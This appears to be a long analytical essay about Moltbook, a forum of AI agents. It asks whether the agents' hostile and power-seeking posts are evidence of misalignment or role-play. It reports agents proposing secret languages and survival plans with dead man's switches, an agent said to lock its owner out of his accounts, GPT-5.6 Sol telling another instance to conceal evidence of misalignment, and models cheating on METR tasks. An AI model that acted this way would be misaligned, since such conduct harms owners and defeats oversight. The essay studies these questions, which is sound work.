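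Comments are a somewhat better measure of attention. The flagged authors received 11.9% of comments, far more than their share of the membership but less than a fifth of their share of votes. Their proposals also didn't spread, which counts against the idea that they were persuading other agents. If they had been, some of those agents should have begun making similar proposals, although a few days may have been too short for that to show.

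### Who the power-seekers were

News of Moltbook's poor security led PropensityLabs to ask how many of the posts people had written. Its follow-up, *Humans on Moltbook*, combined a language model's assessment of each post's style with statistics such as variation in sentence length. The group judged that people had probably written 54 of the 93 flagged posts and about two-thirds of all 1,000. It still thought the original concern stood, because AI-written posts were 1.43 times as likely to be flagged as human ones. AI also wrote 52% of the comments on flagged posts, compared with under 40% elsewhere.

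One agent may account for the 1.43 ratio. The group's figures imply that about 39 of 333 AI posts were flagged for power-seeking, or 12%, against 54 of 667 human posts, or 8%. Senator_Tommy, an account PropensityLabs thought was most likely an AI, wrote about 21 of the flagged posts. If all 21 were counted as AI posts, removing them leaves 18 of 312, or about 6%, which is lower than the human rate. The other 64 authors averaged little more than one flagged post each, too few to show a stable tendency in any of them.

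The figures for comments don't have this problem, and they are the best evidence in either study that AI agents were drawn to the subject. But a comment may be mockery or disagreement. PropensityLabs also acknowledged that people could have pasted in AI-generated text, or given their agents very specific instructions to seek power.

Both studies also treat writing about power as if it were seeking power. PropensityLabs said it was looking for actions and proposals, but Gemini's input was only text. Gemini would have given the same flag to a working pool of shared computers and to a boastful post about an imaginary one. The group's examples of concealment include a message in runes that spells "The swarm has arrived join the collective", from an account whose name included "swarms". PropensityLabs called such codes "extremely concerning", but any reader could have used a chatbot to translate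 this one.

### The broader warning

In its newsletter *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lists five examples, including proposals for a language that only agents could read and one agent's inventory of what it would need to survive without its owner: money, decentralised servers, portable memory and a dead man's switch. The Center calls these results "a harbinger". It argues that watching agents interact can give a sharper sense of what each one tends to do, and that groups of them can also behave in ways nobody predicted. It adds that readers can't always tell whether a post came from an agent, a prankster, or a person prompting an agent to sound disruptive.

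That caution applies to two of the newsletter's own examples. The most alarming is the story of an agent that was told to "save the environment," spammed the forum with advice, and locked its owner out of his accounts until he unplugged the computer. Alexander didn't believe the story, which required far more skill than any other OpenClaw agent had shown. The other is an agent's call for encrypted channels that no human could read. Alexander found that the agent's human user had made the messaging app it preferred, so the post looked more like advertising than rebellion.

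Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Welcome to Moltbook* that debunking any one of the famous examples did little to undermine the general pattern, because nearly all of them closely resembled things that models had already done elsewhere. He agreed that somebody had probably engineered the environmental story, and thought that the more widely a post spread, the more likely it was to be fake in some way. He still welcomed the forum as a wake-up call, and as a chance to find failures while most of the damage would fall on people who had taken the risk themselves.

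This is a good reason not to dismiss the talk just because some of it was staged, but it also limits how much an assessor could learn from Moltbook. If models were already known to write this way when left to themselves, the assessor's estimate should have reflected that before the forum opened, and another thousand posts of the same kind should barely change it.

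## The case for treating the talk as role-play

People who read Moltbook as role-play agreed that models were known to write this way and thought they could explain why. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison reproduces what he told Cade Metz of The New York Times: "Most of it is complete slop". He said that one bot wonders if it is conscious, others reply, and they "play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data". When Metz checked a line saying that the bots had "intrigued" Willison, he suggested "entertained", because he had watched the same thing happen in earlier projects. He still thought the agents had become much more powerful in a few months, and he worried that people could use plain English to coax them into malicious behaviour.

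The Economist gave a similarly mundane explanation for the introspective posts, saying that agents on a social network probably reproduce the way people behave on one because their training data is full of social media exchanges. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Michigan Public (2026) that models are "very much trained on Reddit" and on science fiction. Moltbook combined Reddit's format with science fiction's subject matter. Mollick accepted that many agents were connecting with each other autonomously, but didn't think their posts about hiding information from people or destroying the world reflected true intent.

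Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called the forum "AI theater", though he put more of the blame on people. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a passage in which Heaven says that people controlled even the posts bots wrote, which he calls "more puppetry than autonomy". Heaven also quotes Cobus Greyling, of the software firm Kore.ai, as saying that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction". Greyling's claim is too strong, since the heartbeat can produce a post that nobody asked for.

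If the drama comes from operators' instructions, as in Heaven's explanation, an agent without such instructions should be dull. Willison's explanation is that it comes from the training data, so a default agent should produce some too. Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments were much like all the others. This favours Willison's explanation for the ordinary posts, but Alexander did not report that his Claude wrote anything hostile.

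Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the forum as a wake-up call, was surprised mainly by how boring and clichéd most of it was. The posts looked "normal and imitative and performative" to him, and he agreed with another reader that models produce the same generic material whenever they can write freely. He acknowledged that he might have arrived too late, on 31 January, a day after Alexander found livelier posts.

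A clichéd threat probably comes from the training data, but people have written so much about hostile machines that almost any threat will resemble something in that data. A post about the agent's own circumstances, such as its owner's work or the server it runs on, would be harder to explain that way if the details were true, though often they weren't. Mowshowitz quotes a user whose agent described a conversation with "its human" that had never happened.

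### How a context calls up a character

To continue a forum thread well, a model has to pick up what sort of person is writing, because a furious teenager and a patient moderator would write different next lines. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic in February, argue that models learn to simulate a huge range of characters this way, including real people, fictional ones and robots. Later training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A simple way to describe the effect of context is

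probability of a post = sum over all characters of (probability of the character, given the context × probability that the character would write the post).

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how a model's output can change while the model stays the same. Suppose that, at the start of a thread, the odds that the next writer is a rebellious robot and not an ordinary assistant are 1 to 99. The software then loads three posts by other agents, each four times as likely to appear in a thread of rebellious robots as in a thread of ordinary assistants. If the posts count as independent evidence, the odds rise to 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%. Nobody programs this calculation into a model, and training a model to stay in the Assistant character should make the shift smaller.

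On Moltbook, the context could include a forum reserved for AIs, a lobster theme, a personality file about "becoming someone" and other agents' posts. In much of the fiction about machines talking among themselves, the humans come to harm. Other parts of the site supplied different cues. Willison found a lot of useful information in a community called "todayilearned", where one agent explained how it had learned to control its owner's Android phone. This variation fits the role-play theory, although different agents may have chosen different communities.

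Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, including a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the line with "making paperclips", the standard goal of the runaway AI in thought experiments about takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged that particular goal. The model filled the blank with the best-known AI villain, and a manifesto about rotten humans could come about in the same way.

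### What stands behind the character

This explanation leaves open whether the model has aims of its own besides the character's. In 2022 janus, the researcher later active in Act I, compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people without sharing their goals. janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. A simulator would just as readily produce a character with the opposite aims, or make a villain fail because that fit the story. On this account, the model behind the agent named "Evil" did not share the agent's aims.

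The simulator account doesn't rule out danger. janus also argued that a model trained to predict text can simulate an agent pursuing any goal, with as much skill as the model has. Discussing the account on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offered one possible answer, that a pure simulator isn't dangerous but further training could make it simulate a particular agent, which could have misaligned goals.

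Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors questioned whether a chatbot has one definite character at all. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions who never chooses an object. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible throughout the game. The chatbot likewise keeps open a set of roles that fit the conversation so far, without committing to one. Shanahan and his co-authors did not mean that the model must contain an explicit representation of each role, though researchers have since found measurable patterns for some character traits.

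If the talk is role-play, a single manifesto is one of many posts that the same context could have produced. An assessor with access to the agent's full context could generate the post again a hundred times. If ninety of the new versions were hostile, the context would have largely determined the role. If only three were, the original post was unusual, although with thousands of agents posting every day, such posts would still appear regularly.

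Marks and colleagues are undecided about what is behind the Assistant character. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction: the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model has no goals of its own and runs characters as an operating system runs programs. They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. One humanlike character might also be playing another, faithfully or not. Or the model could be producing a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupt without ever having planned to.

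A hostile post fits the operating-system view well but the shoggoth view surprisingly badly, because a model with hidden goals and any skill at hiding them has good reason not to reveal them in public. Marks and colleagues also report some direct evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model continued with computer code, as if the sentence had come from a programmer's notebook file. With no Assistant to play, the model usually shows no more sign of coherent goals than one that has had no assistant training. Still, they think their observations overall do little to decide between the views, and they expect that much larger amounts of later training could produce goals that belong to no character.

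### One model under three instructions

The role-play view is easiest to apply when the operator's instructions are known. In a hypothetical example, three agents run on the same model and read the same forum, but have different instructions in their personality files. Each posts a call to end human control. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 1% chance that the model is misaligned.

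| Instruction | Chance of such a post if the model is misaligned | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after seeing the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Post something provocative" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| "Go viral" | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3% |
| "Be helpful" | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 17% |

An agent told to be provocative is following instructions when it writes a hostile post, so the post is weak evidence about the model's alignment. Marks and colleagues make the same point about insecure code. Writing it unprompted is evidence of malice, but doing so at a user's request is consistent with being helpful. They compare the requested case to a child who plays a bully in a school play.

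An agent told to go viral should write whatever earns votes. *Moltbook: Social for a Different Species*, an essay in the magazine The Common Reader, quotes an AI-written newsletter: "The platform rewards engagement. Existential crisis is engaging." But the incentive didn't always favour drama. When Alexander first toured the forum, its most upvoted post described a routine coding job done well. An agent copying the top post would have written about code then, but a day later it might have copied the "Total Purge" manifesto. If the amount of hostile talk rises and falls with the votes it earns, that suggests the agents are playing a role.

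The instruction to be helpful does not explain a call to end human control, so the same post is much stronger evidence of misalignment in that row. The chance that a misaligned model would write the post is also low there, because such a model might keep quiet. Someone who favours the role-play explanation would dispute the 0.5%, since the forum and the other agents' posts remain in the context whatever the personality file says. If the forum and those posts alone led a well-behaved model to write such a post 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and the estimate would be about 2%. An assessor could measure that rate by running plainly instructed agents on a private copy of the forum.

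### A role played with working tools

The main objection is that an agent's software carries out commands even when the agent is playing a role. If a rebellious character's next line is a command to delete a folder, the software deletes the folder. ChaosGPT was playing a part that its operator had written, but its searches for weapons were real. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes the forum as straddling the line between AIs imitating a social network and actually having one. Similarly, agents that imitate a conspiracy well enough, using real accounts and passwords, are carrying it out.

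The objection is right that role-played hostility can cause harm, and the role-play theory itself implies this. If context selects a character and the character determines the output, the character should shape an agent's commands as well as its posts. Role-play explains where the hostility came from, but it doesn't make those commands any safer.

A defender can reply that the model may drop the role when the stakes become real, and some of the evidence in *The Persona Selection Model* supports this. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which a coin flip would decide between a simple probability exercise and a plan for poisoning a city's water. Although the model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, it made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the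 same model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds across 50 versions of the test. Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it was given the beginning of a recipe for anthrax, even though the text was not formatted as a conversation. Some of the Assistant's preferences evidently affect what the model writes even when the Assistant isn't speaking.

Poison and anthrax are extreme cases, however, and developers train hard against them. A lobster character is more likely to have the chance to leak a password or turn off a log, and the model's limits may be weaker there. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under another name, which suggests that the Assistant's restraint carries over only partly to other characters. A model also has to recognise that the stakes are real before it can drop a role because of them, and it may not be able to tell a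 real server from an invented one.

An experiment could decide between the objection and the reply. Researchers would take an agent that had called for hiding from humans without being told to, keep its persona and forum feed, and give it a working way to turn off the log its owner reads. They would run the same model as a plain assistant for comparison, and check whether each version believed the log was real. If the hostile agent kept posting but turned off the log no more often than the plain assistant did, the persona would have affected only what it said. If it turned off the log more often, the persona would also have affected what it did, and an assessor should count the persona as part of the risk. Moltbook's public record can't settle this, because it contains the agents' posts but not the commands they ran on their owners' computers.

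## The case for weighing the talk by its causes and effects

On 2 February 2026, after Moltbook's first weekend, Scott Alexander proposed two tests for the forum's posts that an outsider could at least try to apply: whether a real state of affairs caused a post, and whether the post has real effects. Under the second test, one could ask whether a rebellious agent goes on to turn off its owner's log. Alexander suggested leaving aside whether the agents are conscious or "really" care about what they write, because he thought that nobody may ever find out and that the answer has no effect on the world.

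### The two tests

Alexander imagined an agent complaining that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, "the most annoying thing ever". One could check the complaint's causes by finding out whether the agent is working on such a site at all, and whether it complains more when the work would annoy a person, for example because the site has many bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. The owner could also test the claimed hatred by telling the agent the next day to make money with either another crypto site or an online shop. If the complaint makes the agent more likely to pick the shop, Alexander thinks it is natural to say that the crypto project annoyed it, whether or not it felt anything.

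As an example of an effect, Alexander imagined that one of the religions agents were founding on Moltbook banned tool calls on the Sabbath. An agent that can't run commands or fetch pages can do very little work. He asked whether a programmer who had sent an agent to the forum for fun would find projects delayed one day a week. The talk could also have a more useful effect. Many agents complained about losing their memories, and if they built a memory tool that people attached to their own agents, the complaints would have changed something outside the forum.

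Alexander also used his tests to answer the role-play view. He described someone at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord and keeps asking what a real barbarian would do. The player recruits a horde, robs the local bank, defeats the police and overthrows the mayor. By then, whether this is still role-play hardly matters to the town. Similarly, a chatbot that is only playing a helpful assistant still gives a working pasta recipe.

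An agent can pass these tests without being misaligned. An agent that complains truthfully about a buggy website is no danger to anyone, and most owners would welcome a better memory tool. For a hostile post, an assessor needs to ask narrower versions of both questions. Did the hostility come from something other than the operator's instructions and the posts the agent had just read? And does the agent then act against the people it works for?

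### What Alexander found on the forum

Alexander could check only a few posts, with mixed results. One agent described a tweet that turned out to exist. Another, named Emma, told a story set in the previous year, before most people could have had an OpenClaw agent, and other agents doubted it. But Alexander's first post on the forum links to a Reddit comment from eight months earlier that confirmed the story and gave the assistant's name. He couldn't tell whether Emma had kept the memory or its owner had suggested the post. A third agent thanked another for a new way of working and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. Alexander at first took this as a good example of a real effect, then realised that no AI could spend weeks on such a question and that OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks.

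The effects Alexander found were small. Two spam accounts had commented on hundreds of posts, and the other agents' attempts to organise against them were vague and unsuccessful. One agent set up a market where agents could hire people for small tasks, but nobody joined. Another offered a dollar in cryptocurrency for reviewing a product and posting about it, and at least one agent seems to have done the job and been paid. Alexander was willing to believe this had happened without human help.

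Alexander also looked for the prompts behind the posts. The results were interesting if owners were telling their agents to go on Moltbook and have a good time, but an agent told to organise a strike was only doing what it was told. He found only three examples by searching Twitter, and added a fourth from an agent that discussed its prompt instead of carrying it out. Most of the four prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral", and one was "Post something provocative". He pointed out that four is a small number and that people who had given more specific orders might not admit it.

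Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". The agents were good at founding religions, political movements and scams but bad at keeping them going, and after three days the forum was "a graveyard of abandoned projects". Two religions had lasted, with dozens or hundreds of followers. Alexander guessed that direct human guidance, a standing prompt or unusual software explained such exceptions, but admitted that he had no conclusive evidence. The owner of the agent that founded one religion said it had done so while he slept. The guess also makes the verdict hard to disprove, because any project that lasts can be attributed to human help.

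### The strike planned for 1 March

Alexander named one event that would move him towards calling Moltbook real. An agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed a strike against the companies that sell access to models, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours. The provisional date was 1 March 2026, and two other agents had offered to join. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would be the sort of effect he was looking for.

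There appears to be no published report that the strike took place. It probably didn't, but only the agents' owners and the companies involved would have seen three agents change models for a day. A month later, a press release from EIN Presswire (2026) publicized an "AI agents' strike" at Grand Central Terminal in New York on 1 April. Its spokesperson was the octopus mascot of a company called CambrianEdge.ai, and it was evidently a marketing stunt.

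Other events that spring show why an effect has to be traced back to the talk. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), published on 27 March, explained how owners could move their agents to open models, which the company hosts. It was a response to Anthropic limiting Pro and Max subscribers' access to Claude on open agent platforms. If the agents had set a strike date in April, anyone counting requests to Claude could have mistaken the owners' switch for a strike. Alexander had predicted that someone at an AI company might "get spooked" by Moltbook and cut off OpenClaw's access. The restriction seems to partly fulfil that prediction, but Anthropic's stated reason was that its subscriptions were not built for such heavy use.

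### The four-hour limit

Alexander attributed the abandoned projects to a limit of the model behind many of the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had a "time horizon" of four hours, which he took to mean that without human guidance it could do only what a person could do in four hours. A person could write a religion's manifesto in that time, but couldn't build a following. He also asked how agents with such a limit could organise a strike a month ahead.

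The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. An agent with a four-hour horizon might therefore still keep an appointment a month away, because a memory file could store the date and the heartbeat could wake the agent. If its software let it change its own model, joining the strike would take minutes. Recruiting other agents and agreeing on demands would be much harder, so the limit is a better explanation for an agent's failure to do those things.

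Models passed four hours almost immediately. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks. According to METR's January 2026 announcement of its enlarged task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

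The problem was worse by June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR regards none of these figures as robust. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement.

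Models did worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would put the horizon for real work at OpenAI at about 12 minutes.

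The four-hour limit is therefore out of date for well-defined software tasks, so an assessor can't use it to dismiss plots by agents running on current models. But running a religion or a strike looks more like the open-ended work that models still do badly. Alexander's verdict may well be right about the agents he saw, but he expected it to be temporary. He wrote that, with horizons doubling every five months, agents might actually carry out their strikes in a few years. He also warned that once agents could do something, such as trade cryptocurrency on their own, tens of thousands of them would soon be doing it. An assessor might then have little time between the first real case and many more.

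Coordination may depend on the agents' task and their stake in it, as well as on longer horizons. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) studies two later incidents in which agents did coordinate, reaching milestones that none could have reached alone. It suggests they succeeded because they had a hard shared task and a real stake in the outcome, while Moltbook's agents had neither. A shared task isn't enough, however. The same paper cites Silo-Bench, a test in which agents can succeed only by combining what each knows. Over more than 1,600 runs, they communicated actively but failed to turn this into correct joint answers, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks. If the paper's explanation of the two incidents is right, a lack of coordination on a discussion forum is weak evidence of what the same agents would do with a job to finish.

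### How far a post or an act should move the estimate

Alexander's tests can be combined with the likelihood ratio. Looking for a post's causes helps an assessor judge how likely a well-behaved model would have been to write it, and looking for its effects may turn up a harmful act, which is usually much stronger evidence. The figures below are invented. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 9. An operator asks the agent to provoke people, and a misaligned model would respond with a hostile post 3% of the time and an aligned one 2% of the time. The ratio is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so

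odds after the post = 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6,

which is a probability of about 14%. The post is rare under both hypotheses, but that doesn't matter. Probabilities of 90% and 60% would give the same result.

Now suppose the agent deletes its owner's backups without any instruction that could explain it. If a misaligned model would do this 10% of the time and an aligned one 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100. Starting again from 10%, the estimate rises to about 92%. The result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. Agents also delete things by accident or because someone has planted instructions in a web page, and if this happened 2% of the time, the ratio would be 5 and the estimate about 36%. An assessor therefore has to investigate what caused an agent's acts as well as its words.

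Some messages are also actions. METR says the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Such a message may contain no hostility towards people, but an assessor should give it far more weight than a manifesto, because following it would make both agents harder to supervise.

One objection to Alexander's approach is that by the time a hostile post has had an effect, the harm may be done. Staged tests partly answer this by letting researchers look for harmful acts where nobody gets hurt. It is harder to answer the objection that a capable model might hide its acts, because a lack of visible effects is reassuring only if somebody could have seen them. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection.

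### Ten posts by copies of one model

Suppose the assessor finds ten hostile posts, each from a different agent but all running on the same model. Multiplying together ten ratios of 1.5, one for each post, gives about 58, which would raise the estimate from 10% to about 87%. Ten weak pieces of evidence would then count for almost as much as the deleted backups.

Hostile posts from different agents are not independent evidence of misalignment. The agents share a model, so a harmless habit such as a taste for melodrama would show up in all of them. They may also have similar instructions, and they read one another's posts. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, found that early hostile posts in a thread significantly increased conflict in later replies. Agents also posted more after receiving many upvotes. Ten hostile posts in one thread may therefore have a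 single cause.

The correct method is to estimate how likely each post was given the ones before it. After the first hostile post, a misaligned model might add another hostile post 30% of the time and an aligned one 29% of the time. Each later post then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, and all ten posts together raise the estimated probability of misalignment to about 18%.

The calculation that gave 87% also leaves out the posts that were not hostile. Suppose the ten hostile posts came from 400 agents that all received the same request to provoke and could not read one another's posts. The assessor should expect 12 hostile posts at a rate of 3% and 8 at a rate of 2%, and ten is halfway between. When the 390 harmless posts are included, the ratio for the whole set is about 1.06, and the estimate rises from 10% to 10.5%.

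### A screenshot from 100,000 posts

Most people who saw a hostile Moltbook post saw a screenshot that somebody had chosen because it was alarming. By the time Alexander gave his verdict, the forum had 100,000 posts. Suppose an aligned model would write something as bad as the "Total Purge" manifesto once in 10,000 posts, and a misaligned one three times as often. The forum would then contain about 10 such posts if the model was aligned and about 30 if it was not. A person looking for one would almost certainly find it in either case, so the screenshot has a likelihood ratio of practically 1, and the estimated probability of misalignment should stay at 10%. If the assessor had instead drawn a single post at random and it was the manifesto, the ratio would have been 3 and the estimate would have risen to 25%.

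The problem gets worse as a forum grows. Garcia later analysed 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and in a collection that size even a one-in-a-million text should turn up about 23 times. The posts that spread are also an unrepresentative sample of what models write. Li concluded that people were behind the overwhelming majority of the viral stories about hostility and awakening, so a collection of famous screenshots may mostly be evidence of how people behave rather than how models do.

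A hand-picked example can still show that something is possible. If a developer says that its model never calls for harming people unless asked, one unprompted case in the agent's logs disproves the claim. Measuring how often this happens requires a random sample or a full count, and a way to tell who wrote each post.

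## Who wrote the hostile posts and how many there were

People certainly wrote or ordered some of Moltbook's hostile posts, but nobody has established how many. The most detailed attempt, by Li of Tsinghua University, concludes that people were behind nearly all of the hostility that made the news, but its method can't support that strong a conclusion. Studies that only count hostile posts agree more closely with each other. Open contempt for humans was rare, and a few accounts produced a large part of the harmful material.

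### People behind the accounts

Most of the direct evidence about who wrote the posts comes from Moltbook's poor security. According to Li, the security firm Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone, and its records showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how fast a person could register more. 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. A hostile post from the first days may therefore have been written by someone with no connection to the agent named as its author.

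The ratio of 88 to 1 describes registrations, though, and most registered agents apparently never posted. Euronews (2026) put registrations above 2.6 million by 12 February, while *Form Without Function* counts only 120,811 agents that posted anything in the 40 days to 9 March. Among agents with a linked owner on X, the same study found 106,916 owner accounts, nearly all with one agent. About 71% of these accounts had a default picture and no biography, as one would expect if some people had opened spare X accounts to register more agents, so the study goes too far in concluding that there were no bot farms. The Decoder describes researchers who ran several agents on Moltbook and found it trivial to get round the limit of one per person. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* mentions that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, also got past the ban on humans and wrote about it.

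Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AIs, and the third showed a post that did not exist. One critic objected that a link to a marketer doesn't make a post fake. In one case the agent had openly said that its user built the app, and it could still have written the post itself. By then agents had at least one working tool for private messages, ClaudeConnect.

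The objection is fair about authorship, but a post that promotes a user's product is still poor evidence of what the model would write without that user's prompting.

These cases show that people could write as agents and sometimes did, but not what share of the posts they wrote. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days, called authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought the timing of the posts could settle who wrote them.

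### Li's timing test

An agent that posts on a timer should do so at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average makes it possible to compare agents that post at different rates. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.9, so the agent scores about 0.2. Another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6, so it scores 1.5. Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

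The second version of the study, dated 12 February and apparently the latest, covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the forum's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had at least five posts, the minimum needed to be scored. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

Li then traced six themes that had made the news, including machine consciousness, the lobster religion and hostility to humans, to the first agent that posted about each. None of these agents was clearly autonomous, but this finding is weak because only four of the six had a score and autonomous agents were scarce. Four scored agents picked at random would have had about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous one.

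### Irregular timing without a human

An agent can score above 1.0 without any human involvement. One reason is the 44-hour outage at the start of February. Li describes removing gaps between posts that were shorter than a second, but not the gap left by the outage. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.5. Even an agent that posted exactly every four hours from the launch to 10 February, except during the outage, would score slightly over 1.0 and count as human-influenced.

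Moltbook also changed the timer during Li's fourteen days. *Form Without Function* compares archived copies of the forum's instruction files and finds that the interval between checks dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent with ten four-hour gaps followed by twenty half-hour gaps would score 0.99, again with no human involved.

A third reason is that agents don't post every time they wake. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each check, independently of what it did before, its expected score is

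√(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts at half its checks would score about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them would score about 0.95. Neither would count as autonomous, even though a timer wakes both agents and no person intervenes.

Irregular timing can wrongly suggest that a person is writing an account's posts, as the busiest accounts show. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of its 40 days. By its stricter standard, 99 were irregular, but their median gaps were under four minutes, and one produced 58,995 posts and comments at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. These figures include comments, which Li's final scores leave out, but the pattern of rapid bursts and long pauses is typical of software working through batches.

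Irregular timing therefore doesn't establish that a person wrote an account's posts, and for some accounts there is evidence that software did. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) studied 290,251 posts from the first twelve days and described three agents with machine signatures that rule out human control. These three agents wrote about their own memory and identity, so software wrote at least some of the forum's introspective posts.

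Regular timing can't show that an agent's instructions were neutral. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put agents on Moltbook, set a timer to wake them every 20 minutes, and varied their personalities, models and guardrails. Under Li's test, such an agent could have counted as autonomous even if the researchers had told it to be obnoxious. The researchers also restarted some sessions by hand, which would have made the timing less regular without changing who wrote the posts.

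Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents in the Wild* that activity on the forum peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which they take as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively. But many OpenClaw agents run on their owners' computers, and an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would follow the same daily pattern.

Li's first version, dated 7 February, had some independent support, since irregular agents more often belonged to X accounts with no followers and their posts looked more promotional. Both links disappeared in the second version, which covers more posts and excludes comments from scoring, so Li's case now rests mainly on the outage. The human-influenced share also rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. Li attributes the rise partly to the longer observation period, but observing an agent for longer doesn't increase human control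 over it.

### The fall in anti-human posts

The timing scores don't show whether humans were behind the hostile posts. The agent that Li identified as the first to post anti-human content scored 0.881, which is in the upper part of the mixed range but below the threshold for human influence. By the formula above, an agent that posted at random on about 22% of its checks would have the same expected score. Li found this agent by searching for keywords that included "humans are" and "obsolete", so the first match could have been a post praising humans or one about old software.

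Li therefore compared posts from before and after the outage. Li reasoned that, with every agent's key cancelled, posts that depended on human effort would disappear, while posts that agents produced by themselves would continue. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards, the largest fall among the six themes.

That argument depends on which agents were slow to return, and Li gives two incompatible accounts. In one, human-influenced agents came back first and made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In the other, heartbeat agents resumed before people re-engaged because they "required no manual reconfiguration". The second account conflicts with the fact that cancelling the keys stopped every agent until someone reconnected it. The first account raises a different problem. If people were behind the hostility and their agents returned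 first, anti-human posts should have been especially common just after the restart.

Differences between the study's two versions are also evidence against the cancelled keys as the cause. In the first version, with data up to about 5 February, 0.14% of posts after the restart were anti-human. Adding five more days of data lowered the figure to 0.06%. Anti-human posts therefore became even rarer as operators had more time to reconnect.

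Pranksters may have left for good, which would fit Li's conclusion. Newcomers could also have caused the fall. More than 37,000 agents posted for the first time after the study's initial period, and promotional material was growing as a share of posts, so hostile posts could have become a smaller share even if their number had stayed the same. The subject may also have lost its novelty for both people and agents. Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean that people were behind the posts, because in Li's data the phrase "my human" also became almost four times rarer after the restart, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions rather than to people.

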